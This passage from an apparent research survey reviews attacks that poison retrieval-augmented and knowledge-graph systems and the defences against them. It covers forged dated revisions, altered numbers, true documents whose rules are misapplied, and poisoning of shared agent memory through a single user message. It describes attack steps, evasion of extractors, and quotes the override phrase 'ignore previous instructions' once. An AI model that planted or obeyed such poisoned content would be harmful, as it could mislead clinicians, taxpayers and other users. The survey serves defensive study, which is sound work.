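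Neither check considers what a rule requires. If an attacker copied a genuine rule and changed one number, the false rule would use the vocabulary of a single category. Solanki and colleagues leave such single-category attacks to future work. Their simulation also uses a verified copy of the 60 rules to score missions, and a hospital with a similar copy could find an added rule by comparing its rules against it.

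### False guidelines and faulty clinical reasoning

Two medical benchmarks start after retrieval and test how models respond to the false guidance. For *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) wrote poisoned documents from ten templates. Some of these corrupt rules: they raise a dose, remove a contraindication, extend a finding about one group to all patients, or present old advice as the latest update. Others fabricate citations or exaggerate evidence. A language model graded each answer for harm from 0 to 4, where 2 means the answer could mislead and 3 means it could cause serious harm.

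Without a defence, the share of seriously harmful answers ranged from 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-32B to 64.1% for MMed-Llama-3-8B, a model tuned for medicine. Medical tuning didn't seem to help overall, as all six medical models had higher rates than six of the seven general-purpose ones. If answers that could merely mislead also count as failures, all 13 models failed more than half the time.

The defences had mixed results. Telling the model to rank its own instructions above retrieved text reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's rate of serious harm from 7.8% to 1.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's rose slightly, from 37.5% to 39.1%. Using a smaller model to remove instructions from the retrieved documents raised MMed-Llama-3-8B's rate to 75%. This kind of filter is poorly suited to catching a false dose, which contains no instruction to remove.

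These percentages are rough. Only 64 of the test questions came with poisoned documents, so the improvement for Qwen-2.5-72B amounts to four answers. Lee and colleagues also counted an answer as harmful whenever the grading model's output was unreadable, which happened for more than a quarter of all attacked answers. When they excluded unreadable grades, MMed-Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 64.1% to 21.9%. A second grading model ranked the 13 models in much the same order, but a third did not. The main results also pool all ten templates, so they don't show how many failures came from false rules.

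Lee and colleagues added two stronger models, gpt-5.5 and gemini-2.5-pro, in July 2026. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer to any of the 64 questions. The grader marked 41% of gpt-5.5's answers and 55% of gemini-2.5-pro's as potentially misleading, and about 80% of each model's answers as refusals. These percentages add up to more than 100% for each model, so the grader must have marked some refusals as misleading.

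The second benchmark uses multiple-choice exam questions, for which no grader has to judge harm. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, had a language model write material that favours a particular wrong option. Some of it is evidence, such as an outdated guideline or a reversed contraindication. The rest is faulty reasoning, such as an argument that settles on a diagnosis too early. They kept an item only if at least two of three model judges found its error subtle. Models that simply used the material did much worse than on the same questions without it:

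- With poisoned evidence, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%.
- With poisoned reasoning, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 59.1%.

In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 86.4% of the evidence questions correctly from memory and 54.7% with the poisoned passage, even with a warning in the prompt that retrieved evidence might be unsafe. A method called Astute RAG, which has the model write down what it remembers and then reconcile that with the passage, reached 91.1%. But on clean questions about the findings of particular research papers, where the passage is needed, it scored 54.8%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary retrieval.

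To avoid this trade-off, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to choose among five ways of answering each question, based partly on a second model's assessment of the evidence. The program scored 88.1% on the poisoned evidence and 70.5% on the research questions, and used nearly six model calls per question.

Exam questions favour any defence that relies on a model's memory, because they cover medicine that models have seen many times in training. A hospital's own threshold for drug X is more like a finding from one research paper. The model has little to compare it with, so a false threshold of 15 could be much harder to reject than a false exam answer.

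A medically trained reviewer examined 196 of the poisoned items and found most of them plausible, though 13 supported the correct answer. The reviewer gave the top subtlety rating to 26 of 28 reversed contraindications but to none of the 28 outdated guidelines. Reversed contraindications may be the more dangerous of the two because they take only a small edit.

### Altered amounts in tax rules

The smallest edit is the drug X edit, which changes one number in an otherwise genuine text. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) studied the equivalent in US tax guidance, where an insider changes the amount of a deduction or a limit. Many defences against planted documents compare embeddings, but Patil shows that changing a number barely changes the embedding. Raising one deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity between the two versions at 0.9998, where 1 means identical.

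Patil also gives a proof, which assumes that an embedding is the average of n vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and that changing one token leaves the other tokens' vectors the same. If the number takes up t tokens and changing a token moves its vector by at most B, the whole embedding moves by at most (t/n)B, however large the change in dollars. In the transformer models that Patil tested, each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof. Across 174 altered passages, the similarity averaged 0.998 or higher on both models.

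RAGShield extracts each amount from a passage, uses a list of patterns to work out what the amount refers to, and compares it with amounts given for the same item elsewhere in the collection. Patil tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, making 430 alterations that each changed an amount by $1 to $1,000 or lowered it by about 3%. RAGShield flagged all 430, while a check based only on embeddings missed 351 (81.6%).

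The 430 alterations all involved amounts that appear in at least two passages, which is true of only 86 of the 199 kinds of amount that RAGShield found in the collection. The perfect score therefore confirms that redundancy exposes a changed number, but it doesn't apply to the other 113 kinds, which had no second passage to compare. In a separate test with three sources for each amount, the detection rate fell from 83% to 46% when all three were corrupt.

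Patil's false-alarm test is not very informative either, because its 100 general-knowledge passages contained no government figures that could trigger an alarm. Tax guides contain many worked examples whose amounts differ from the official ones for good reason, and these could trigger false alarms. An attacker who knows how the extractor works can also evade it. Three of the seven disguises tested, including writing an amount in words, got past it every time.

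Patil tested whether the altered amounts reach the final answer, but only on eight questions with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. TinyLlama repeated the false amount in all eight answers without RAGShield and gave the right amount in seven with it. RAGShield also works only on numbers, so there would be no altered amount to find if an attacker changed "withhold" to "consider withholding" or added an exception.

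### False links split between two documents

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plant two documents that lead a model to a false conclusion only when it combines them. In their example, the user asks who won the 2018 football World Cup. One planted document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other states that the same team won both competitions. The model can then infer that Argentina won the World Cup, although neither document states this.

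The first document states a false fact. The second supplies a premise linking two particular events, so it isn't a rule in the full sense, but it acts like one by carrying a conclusion from one case to another. The attack therefore mixes the two kinds of corruption.

The attack reached success rates of 83% to 90% on Gemini-2.0-Flash, with two planted documents among the passages the model read. The planted logic was only partly responsible. Each document also ends with a short phrase that presents it as verified or tells the model to apply the link. The attacker searches for phrases that work, first for questions in general and then, if necessary, for the particular question, testing up to 25 versions on the target system. This table compares the versions on three standard sets of questions:

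| Version of the attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted logic alone | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| With one general pair of phrases | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| With a search for each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The general phrases added little overall and made results worse on MS MARCO. Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. An attacker who can't test versions on the target should expect results closer to the first two rows, which are still high enough to matter.

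The full attack also worked against five filters designed to remove planted documents, with success rates between 15% and 79%. One defence aimed at the attack has the model answer from each document separately and then takes a majority vote, so the model never reads the attack's two halves together. This reduced the attack's success on every set of questions, but it also noticeably reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where questions require combining passages. The defence would reduce accuracy with guidelines too, because the rule for drug X and a patient's kidney score are normally in different documents, and a model that reads them separately can't apply one to the other.

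### Invented revisions

In the last attack, from *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues plant a single document that presents the correct answer as the established record and then reports a correction, with a date, that replaces it. When asked how many episodes a television season had, the model retrieves a text that gives the established count as 23 but cites a production record confirming 24, and it answers 24.

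This attack exploits a rule that models seem to apply without being told to, namely that a later authoritative correction replaces an earlier statement. The attacker only needs to forge a document that satisfies this rule, without changing the rule itself. The attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it treats as reliable, where it reports gaps in the record, and whether it would accept an official update. The attacker then drafts the document offline, testing it on other models, and adds it to the collection once.

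With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the attack succeeded on 82 of 100 questions from Natural Questions, 82 from HotpotQA and 40 from MS MARCO. The best of four rival single-document attacks succeeded on 65, 63 and 60. A plain command injection also did better on MS MARCO, with 48. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the invented revision, because the planted document also draws on what the attacker learned from questioning the target.

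Astute RAG was the most effective of the three defences tested, reducing the attack's success rate to 30%, 46% and 21%. It helps here because the model learned the true answers in training. That training is less useful against a forged revision of a guideline, because a genuine revision would also contradict what the model learned. If the hospital really had lowered drug X's threshold from 30 to 15 last month, a model that relied on its training would still apply 30.

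## Experiments in which the facts are true, and why fact-checking misses the error

A good enough fact-checker could in principle catch invented criteria, altered tax amounts and forged revisions, because they all contain something false. But an attacker can also mislead a model with documents that are entirely true, which contain no false statement for a fact-checker to find. Fact-checkers can also miss a false rule because of how they break a document down.

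### How fact-checking defences work

A *fact-checking defence* is a filter that tests whether evidence supports the statements in a document, or whether other documents agree with them. One common design works claim by claim:

1. Split each document into short claims, each of which can be true or false.
2. Look for evidence about each claim in a trusted source or in the other documents.
3. Test whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.
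4. Remove or mark down the claims that fail.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) represents claims as entity, relation and object ("coltsfoot supports sleep"), and lowers a claim's risk score as more sources support the claim. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connects claims from different documents in a graph using natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

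Another design judges each document separately, so that several copies of a lie cannot reinforce one another. In *TRIS* (2026), a language model first answers the question from memory, then summarises what each document claims and judges whether the claim fits its answer. TRIS drops a document only if it strongly contradicts the model's answer and shows no sign of reporting a legitimate update. If the model isn't confident, the document stays. Other systems get a separate answer from each document and keep the answer that most documents support.

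Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure each document's influence instead. Their program answers the question with all the retrieved documents, then again with each one left out, which takes six answers for five documents. It scores each document as

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH is how much less uncertain the model becomes without it. The program discards the document with the highest score. In tests on altered versions of Natural Questions, this reduced the attack success rate to zero.

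Kumar and colleagues limit their claims to "factual corpus poisoning" and to questions with factual answers. Their definition of the term includes corrupted reasoning steps, and some of their altered passages only flip a key word, much as the drug X edit changes a number. They exclude attacks on opinions and documents that contain instructions to the model. Their tests therefore don't show how the filter would handle a guideline that an agent applies to many different cases.

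### The drug X edit, step by step

Suppose an attacker has changed the guideline to "withhold drug X from any patient whose kidney-function score is below 15", and an agent must decide whether to give the drug to a patient who scores 20.

The program can miss the error when it splits the text into claims. The patient's score is a complete claim by itself, and so is the rule if its condition stays attached, but an exception is easier to lose. If the attacker leaves the 30 in place and adds "this limit does not apply to patients who have taken the drug before", a triple such as "drug X, withheld below, 30" has no room for the exception. The program would then check the genuine claim and pass it, while the model would also read the exception.

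Next, the program looks for evidence. The patient records confirm the 20 but contain nothing about the threshold. If the program searches the hospital's own documents, the closest match to the forged rule will be the forged guideline, so it has to search an independent source, which may have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), one model caught only 7% of the outdated clauses in a small sample when links were missing from the register of amendments.

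Checking against an authentic copy of the guideline may still miss the change, because the result depends on how the program words the claim. "The threshold is 15" contradicts "the threshold is 30", but "withhold drug X below 15" follows from "withhold drug X below 30". A program that takes the second pair literally would therefore report that the genuine guideline supports the forged one. A language model might well detect that the numbers differ, but only by comparing the two rules rather than testing whether one supports the other.

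If the authentic copy doesn't mention returning patients, it neither supports nor contradicts the forged exception. A filter that removed every unsupported claim would catch the exception, but it would also remove any genuine local rule that only one document states.

TRIS would probably keep the forged guideline too, because the model has not learned the hospital's own threshold and so cannot compare it with the 15. The model might have learned the correct limit for a well-known drug such as metformin, but the attacker could then make the 15 look like a legitimate update by presenting it as part of a revised edition.

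Voting among documents has the same weakness as blame scores, because an attacker can win by adding enough copies. *Cordon-MAS* includes this attack in its tests because false claims that agree with one another lower its risk score. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which plants invented news stories to change language models' forecasts, measured the effect of extra copies. Against a defence that divides the retrieved articles into separate groups, one story reversed 15% of forecasts and four versions of it reversed 38%. The paper also tested an easier attack, changing one fact in a genuine article, which is a change of the same size as the drug X edit. A filter meant to remove fabricated articles passed 65% of the altered ones.

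RAGuard's filter has trouble when only one document contains the rule. Removing the guideline would change the answer a great deal whether the guideline was genuine or forged. The uncertainty term is supposed to tell the two apart, because a model should become less certain when it loses a genuine document. But the model would also become less certain when it loses the forged guideline, because it would then have no threshold.

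Comparing the threshold with an independent copy could still expose the 15, but it would not help if every document were accurate.

### True documents and a misplaced rule

Fan and colleagues designed an attack, LENS, to mislead a model without false statements. It exploits the mistake in their Android example, where a model applies the kernel patches' GPLv2 licence to most Android software. In symbols, Fan and colleagues write their condition for a rule to apply as:

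Applicable(r, T) holds if and only if σ(r) covers scope(T)

Here r is the rule, σ(r) is its documented scope, T is the task, and scope(T) is the scope of the answer requested. F is the set of facts in the documents, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The rule can lead from F to t, written r(F) = t, even when it does not apply to T. In the example, F includes the fact that Android depends on the kernel, and t is "GPLv2".

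An attack fits their definition only if it meets five conditions:

- The planted documents' claims are true within their stated scopes, and none directly gives the wrong answer.
- Evidence for the right answer is still in the model's input.
- The rule and its scope are visible there too.
- The rule does not apply to the question.
- The model nevertheless gives the attacker's answer.

The equivalent for drug X would be a document that correctly gives a limit of 15 for drug Y and another that correctly describes how similar the two drugs are. Every statement passes a fact-check, but the agent gives drug X to the patient who scores 20, even though it also has the correct limit of 30 for drug X.

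LENS automates the search for such cases. Language-model agents choose a rule and a question outside its scope, and record the condition that would have made the rule apply. They then draft two or three documents and test them with a local search engine and a stand-in model, revising the text if the documents don't reach the model or don't mislead it. They stop when the stand-in gives the wrong answer in at least 10 of 20 tries. The system under attack receives the documents only after this point.

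Fan and colleagues made 4,000 attempts, 1,000 on each of four standard sets of questions. They chose unambiguous questions that three target models (Qwen3.6-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) had all answered correctly without planted documents. Each model then answered each question 20 times. On average, 47.1% of the answers were the one the attacker wanted, ranging from 34.3% on Natural Questions to 57.1% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. This average counts an attempt as zero if LENS failed to produce acceptable documents, which happened 1,243 times. When all the planted documents reached the model, the rate was 71.9%.

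An automated attacker can break its rules by including a false statement, so people independently checked documents from a fixed list of 240 attempts. The models gave the attacker's answer in 47.2% of these attempts. The rate was 36.1% when Fan and colleagues counted only errors caused by documents that passed the check. Nearly a quarter of the attack's successes therefore came from documents that broke the rules, and 36.1% is the better estimate of how often the attack succeeds with true documents.

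In 1,240 of the 4,000 attempts, the rule belonged to a service that the attacker was assumed to operate, such as a site with its own way of classifying things. An attacker can make such a rule true by adopting it. But the attack did not depend on these rules, since it succeeded 48.7% of the time with rules that outsiders could check.

The most informative test used pairs of questions. For each of 240 sets of documents, Fan and colleagues wrote a second question that the rule does cover, such as which licence applies to Android's kernel patches, and gave the models the same documents with both questions.

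| Documents in the model's input | Attacker's answer, question outside the rule's scope | Correct answer, question within it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence only | 1.2% | 91.8% |
| With neutral text of the same length | 1.9% | 89.9% |
| With the LENS documents | 70.8% | 84.7% |

The 70.8% is higher than the overall 47.1% largely because all 240 cases had finished documents.

A filter that checks only the documents must give the same result for both questions. Keeping the documents allows the error, but removing them also removes a rule that someone may legitimately need. Better fact-checking would not solve this problem, because the error comes from how the rule is matched to the question.

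### Recognising a boundary and ignoring it

The models could have avoided most of these errors with the information they had. The rule's scope was visible in 95.4% of the inputs. When Fan and colleagues rewrote the scope more clearly, without changing the facts or the number and order of the documents, the error rate fell from 70.8% to 22.6%. Making the existing statement of scope more prominent reduced it to 25.9%. With general reminders to consider scope, and with other prompts that gave the model a second pass of equal length, the error rate was still between 48.6% and 61.9%.

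Fan and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each rule applied. The models answered correctly 82% to 85% of the time, averaged over the rules that applied and those that did not. For 76.2% of the answers that matched the attacker's target, the same model correctly judged the rule inapplicable when asked. Among documents that had passed the independent check, the figure was 74.7% (281 of 376 answers).

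So a model can often recognise a rule's limits and still apply the rule outside them when answering. The direct question draws attention to the rule's scope, so it doesn't prove that the model had made the same judgment while writing its answer. It does show that the model could usually make that judgment, an ability that a defence could use.

None of the three target models is among the strongest available. In MPIB's medical tests, newer models gave far fewer seriously harmful answers after reading false guidance. They might also be better at applying a rule only to the cases it covers, but the LENS experiments don't test this.

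### Other evidence that true documents mislead

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, found a related weakness in agents that run their own searches. They changed one condition in a question so that its answer changed, then planted true documents answering the altered question for agents working on the original. In their example, an agent is asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture, finds a document about the film that was initially announced, and answers with that film. The documents contain facts about a similar question rather than rules, but the agent makes the same mistake of using something true outside its scope.

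Three agents answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Their accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on XBench. Accuracy rose in one of the twelve combinations of agent and benchmark, from 43.0% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp+. A true document about a similar question can be a useful clue, and the paper describes a case in which Gemini used one that way.

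These losses are much smaller than the ones LENS caused. LENS revises its documents until they mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, and their agents could keep searching after reading a planted document. How often an agent opens planted documents also seems to matter. In traces from XBench, planted snippets appeared in the search results for all 100 questions, but Gemini opened a planted document in only two runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi. Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer more often when it saw the planted document late in its search (15% of questions) than when it saw it early (9%).

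LENS is therefore closer to a determined attack on a simple system, while *Lazy Grounding* shows what unoptimised documents can do to an agent with more freedom. Neither shows how often such documents would appear in real search results. Zhang and colleagues simulated the search to avoid putting misleading pages on the web, and Fan and colleagues assumed the planted documents were already in the collection.

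Gondhalekar and Patel's *COMA* (2026), short for "compositional misleading attack", also concerns true documents that mislead in combination, as Fan and colleagues describe it. It deals with RAG systems used for security. Its proposed defence is counterfactual, in that it considers how the answer would change if the evidence were different. Fan and colleagues included a detector based on this idea among their comparisons, one that looks for changes caused by a document's content. Their paired questions suggest a difficulty for any such detector. The LENS documents can determine the answer to both questions, so their influence alone does not show which use is wrong.

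*TopoGuard* (2026) offers weaker evidence, because its planted documents are not all true. One introduces the subject of a question, another describes a wrong answer without linking it to the subject, and a third loosely connects the two. The model gave the wrong answer in 17 of 50 cases and declined to answer in 18. *TopoGuard* classifies only four of the 17 errors as faulty reasoning. In the other 13, the model had merely associated the wrong answer with the subject, which is different from misapplying a rule.

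Fact-checking of human speech has a similar limit. *RCMN* (2026) collects 2,216 cases of public discourse, most of them misleading, and concludes that checking whether an individual claim is true is not enough to tell whether it misleads.

### Checking whether a rule applies

Since models can often recognise that a rule doesn't apply, Fan and colleagues built a defence that makes them check. An *applicability check* tests whether a rule's stated scope covers the question. Theirs uses two calls to a language model:

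1. The first call works out what the question requires, finds the rules in the documents along with their stated scopes, and judges whether each rule applies. It must point to the passage that supports each judgment.
2. The second call receives these verdicts, with an instruction to use only the rules marked applicable, and writes the answer.

The documents remain in place throughout. The check excludes the kernel rule for the question about most Android software but allows it for the question about kernel patches.

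Fan and colleagues compared this with other checks that had the same information and similar computing budgets. All the checks below used two calls.

| Check | Attacker's answer, outside the rule's scope | Correct answer, within it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening each passage | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Fact-checking | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| General second look | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Judging the documents as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
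| Checking that the evidence fits the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Applicability check | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Fact-checking reduced error by less than six points, partly because Fan and colleagues had built the documents to contain nothing false. Even that small improvement may have little to do with checking facts, because a general second look helped slightly more. The two checks that compared documents with one another or with the task reduced error much more, but they also lost more correct answers in cases where the rule does apply.

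The model's verdicts on applicability help little unless they constrain its answer. When Fan and colleagues had the model judge applicability but did not restrict its final answer, the error rate was 52.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that a single instruction also did little to protect accuracy. They told an agent to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The agent gave the neighbouring answer 14.3% of the time instead of 20.7%, but the planted documents still lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.0 without the instruction.

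The applicability check detected 84.2% of the attacks but also wrongly flagged 7.9% of the legitimate uses. If one question in 1,000 were under attack and these rates held, the check would flag about 79 legitimate uses for every attack it faced. The check lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by only three points, so most of these false alarms might do little harm, but a hospital could not treat each one as a security incident.

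### How LENS compares with plain false documents

The experiments don't show that an attacker should prefer true documents. With no defence, PoisonedRAG, which plants a false document, succeeded 67.3% of the time with one document per question, while LENS succeeded 47.1% of the time with two or three. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira et al., 2026) describes a third attack, which spreads a false message over several documents that are each plausible alone, and which succeeded 60.0% of the time.

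Fan and colleagues ran these attacks, and a version of the Criteria Attack adapted to RAG, against five published defences: RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, SeCon-RAG, TrustRAG and PRA-RAG. The defences isolate documents, estimate their reliability or combine separate answers. The middle column gives the range across the five.

| Attack | No defence | Published defences | Applicability check |
|---|---|---|---|
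| PoisonedRAG | 67.3% | 12.1%–31.4% | 28.9% |
| Micro-Collaborative Poisoning | 60.0% | 16.9%–32.4% | 26.7% |
| Adapted Criteria Attack | 41.8% | 16.4%–29.6% | 13.7% |
| LENS | 47.1% | 21.8%–37.4% | 11.9% |

Existing defences offer some protection even when the facts are true. Every published defence lowered LENS's success rate, and PRA-RAG cut it by more than half. Several of them prevent the model from reading the documents together, which may break the link that LENS relies on. They were still less effective against LENS, which kept between 46% and 79% of its original success rate, than against the plain lies of PoisonedRAG, which kept between 18% and 47%.

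The applicability check did better than all five against the two attacks that misuse criteria, but PRA-RAG did better against the two that rely on false statements. The applicability check also helped against PoisonedRAG, which is a little surprising because a document can be false without containing a rule. Part of the benefit may come from having the model state what the question requires before it answers.

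### What the applicability check can guarantee

Fan and colleagues also prove that an ideal version of the check would block this kind of error completely. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The system records every use of a rule that affects the answer, with the correct rule and scope.
2. The check never approves a rule that does not apply.
3. Only approved uses of rules enter the reasoning.
4. The answer depends on that reasoning alone.

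A misplaced rule can affect the answer only if the check approves it, which the second assumption excludes. If the check returns "unknown", the system leaves the rule out. A check that always returned "unknown" would therefore satisfy the proof, but it would also block every legitimate rule. To protect correct answers, the check must also approve every rule that applies, and the system must then use it.

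The working version falls short of all four assumptions. A language model extracts the rules and scopes, sometimes wrongly, and the second call's prompt instructs the model to obey the verdicts, but nothing enforces this. When Fan and colleagues replaced the extracted tasks, rules, scopes and verdicts with human-checked ones, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 5.4%. The remaining errors occurred even though the model had the right verdicts.

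Attackers can target these weak points. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts, Fan and colleagues let the attacker design documents to confuse the check. The most effective combination of methods raised the error rate from 12.1% to 24.1%, though fewer of its documents passed the independent validity check (69 of 100 instead of 77). No single step caused most of the 160 failures they examined. About a quarter began with a mistake about the rule or its scope, another quarter with a wrong verdict, and most of the rest with a model ignoring the verdict or misreading the task.

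The attacks also left each rule's stated scope accurate, but an attacker with write access could change it. If the attacker edited the document about drug Y to state that its limit of 15 also covers drug X, the check would approve the rule because the new scope covers the question. Many genuine guidelines don't state their scope clearly, and Fan and colleagues tested only rules that do.

The check would also miss the original drug X edit. The guideline covers every patient who might receive drug X, whether its threshold is 30 or 15, so the forged version is just as applicable as the genuine one. Fan and colleagues let the user or the application decide which sources may supply rules. If the hospital's guideline is an approved source, the check will approve the forged threshold of 15.

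## Experiments on relations and summaries in knowledge graphs

In the experiments on text, a planted document reached the model largely as the attacker wrote it. With a knowledge graph, a program first breaks the documents into entities and relations, and this step defeats many attacks that work on ordinary RAG. But many questions can depend on the same relation, so one false relation can change several answers.

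### How GraphRAG builds a graph and answers from it

Microsoft's GraphRAG is the standard example. It builds its graph before anyone asks a question:

1. A program cuts the documents into overlapping passages.
2. A language model lists the entities in each passage and the relations between them, such as "drug X, withheld below, 30".
3. The program merges duplicate entities and joins everything into one graph.
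4. It groups closely connected entities into *communities*, and a language model writes a summary of each. Large communities contain smaller ones, so the summaries form a hierarchy.

There are two ways to search the graph. *Local search* picks the entities and relations most similar to the question, while *global search* ranks communities by how well their summaries match the question. A language model then writes the answer from the search results. Other systems vary the design. HippoRAG 2, for example, ranks entities by following links outward from those in the question, using scores computed in advance.

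In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects against planted documents. They ran several attacks on questions about stories, medicine and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. PoisonedRAG was designed for ordinary RAG, while GRAGPoison and KEPo were designed for graphs. The table shows the attacks' average success rates.

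| Attack | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, global search | GraphRAG, local search | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 10.7% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 10.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 31.7% | 72.2% | 61.7% |

All three attacks worked equally well on ordinary RAG and less well on graphs. Chen and colleagues explain that an injected command such as "ignore previous instructions" contains no entities or relations, so nothing from it enters the graph. A planted false statement does enter, but it often forms a small community with few links to the rest, which the search ranks low. Global search is the hardest to attack because a few planted relations barely affect how well a large community matches a question.

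### Relations shared by many questions

GRAGPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, gets around this by targeting relations that several questions share. Suppose clinicians ask whether drug X suits a patient who scores 20, which of two drugs suits a patient who scores 25, and how many patients on a ward must stop taking drug X. All three answers depend on "drug X, withheld below, 30". The attacker adds a competing relation, "drug X, withheld below, 15", in a text that presents it as more recent. Leaving out this time order lowered the attack's success rate by 18.3 percentage points on average.

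Each poisoning affected about 2.3 to 3.4 questions. This figure shows how far a change to a shared relation can spread, but the relation doesn't have to be a rule, because many questions can also depend on a fact such as who directed a film.

Other researchers have rerun GRAGPoison and got very different success rates. On GraphRAG, Chen and colleagues report averages of 10.7% and 53.8%, while *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) reports 85.6% and 88.7%. The two groups used mostly different questions and defined success differently. Park and colleagues counted any answer that went from right to wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only answers that supported the attacker's claim. Making a system answer wrongly is easier than making it give a particular wrong answer, so the lower figures are the better guide for someone worried about an error the attacker chooses, such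 as a threshold of 15.

KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, uses a longer invented history. The text describes an invented earlier stage that leads up to a true, dated statement, then a series of developments that ends with the false statement, usually dated to the day of the attack. For drug X, the text might give the genuine threshold of 30, describe a new trial, and end with a revision to 15. Because the text includes the genuine threshold, the graph builder is likely to attach the false revision to the existing entry for drug X. A search that finds the genuine entry can then also return the false one.

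Chen and colleagues support this design with a calculation based on *conditional perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

C(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to Y, and |Y| is Y's length in tokens. Let f be the true statement, f\* the false one, and L the invented history that connects them. On its own, f\* contradicts f, so p(f\* | f) is low and the perplexity is high. With the history included, the probability of the whole text is

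p(L, f\* | f) = p(L | f) × p(f\* | L, f)

The second factor is close to 1 if the history makes the ending almost certain. Chen and colleagues also assume that the history is more probable than the bare false statement. If L and f\* have ℓ tokens each, the perplexity falls from p(f\* | f)^(−1/ℓ) to about p(L | f)^(−1/2ℓ).

Part of this fall comes from spreading the surprise over twice as many tokens. The calculation also doesn't show that a graph search will rank the text higher, because the search doesn't rank by perplexity. Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test, removing parts of the story. On the story questions with LightRAG, a lighter variant of GraphRAG, the full attack succeeded 50.7% of the time with global search and 63.3% with local search. Without either part of the invented history, the rates were 29.3% and 36.6%. The history helps considerably, but the attack keeps more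 than half of its success rate without it.

Rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious commands each lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one point. None of these defences checks whether the revision took place. GRAGPoison and KEPo exploit the same precedence rule as the invented revisions planted in text. A defence would need to find out who issued the revision.

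### Conflicting relations in shared memory

GRAGPoison and KEPo require the attacker to be able to add documents to the collection. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed that an ordinary user account can be enough if agents share a memory. They used Mem0, a widely used memory framework that can store what an agent learns as a graph. Mem0 uses a language model to extract entities and relations from each conversation, merges duplicates, and gives similar relations the same name. To answer a question, it retrieves the relations around the entities in that question.

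The attacker sends the agent one normal-looking message. A genuine relation has the form (a, r, v), where a is the entity, r the relation and v its value. The message is meant to make the system store (a, r′, v′), where the system treats r′ as equivalent to r but v′ conflicts with v. In one example, the memory contains a finding that increased nitric oxide is crucial to how a diabetes drug's effects develop over time, and the attacker's message adds a relation that denies this. When another user later asks about it, the agent answers "no".

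Luo and colleagues tested 565 questions across three kinds of assistant, using GPT-5.5 to build the graph and answer the questions. The attack succeeded on 94.5% of medical questions, 90.0% of shopping questions and 97.0% of tasks that involved calling workplace tools. A message that only stated the false claim succeeded 28.9% of the time on average, and 7.6% of the time on the tool tasks. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, so users would have little reason to suspect the memory.

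The attacker's main difficulty is getting the false relation stored and retrieved. The system retrieved ShadowMerge's relation for 94.8% of questions, and the attack's overall success rate was 93.8%, so the agent almost always followed the false relation once the system retrieved it. Mem0 kept the conflicting values without resolving them. When it retrieved the false relation, it ranked that relation first 91.6% of the time.

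These conditions favoured the attacker. Each memory held only 20 background conversations and one genuine conversation about the target, so a single false statement had little competition. Doubling the background to 40 conversations left the success rate at 90.0% in a smaller test, but a company's memory could hold thousands, with many genuine statements on the same point. The attacker also needs to guess what other users will ask.

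The tool tasks are the closest to rule corruption. Luo and colleagues give the example of a forged convention about which value to use when calling a tool. The convention applies to every later call it covers, so it functions as a rule even though the memory stores it in the same form as a fact about one customer.

Rewording each message before storing it didn't lower the attack's average success rate, which was 91.3% with and without rewording in a smaller sample, because the reworded message still contained the same entity, relation and false value. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing new values with existing ones, checking whether the user has authority to set them, and limiting which unresolved conflicts other users can see. They did not test these ideas. The first, a consistency check, could work here because the genuine value is still in the memory, but someone would have to choose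 between the two values.

### Swaps that preserve types

A check on types would be less useful. ShadowMerge selects only false values in the same format as the true answer, so it replaces a label with another label or a product with another product. A rule that restricts which types of value a relation can take would allow such a change.

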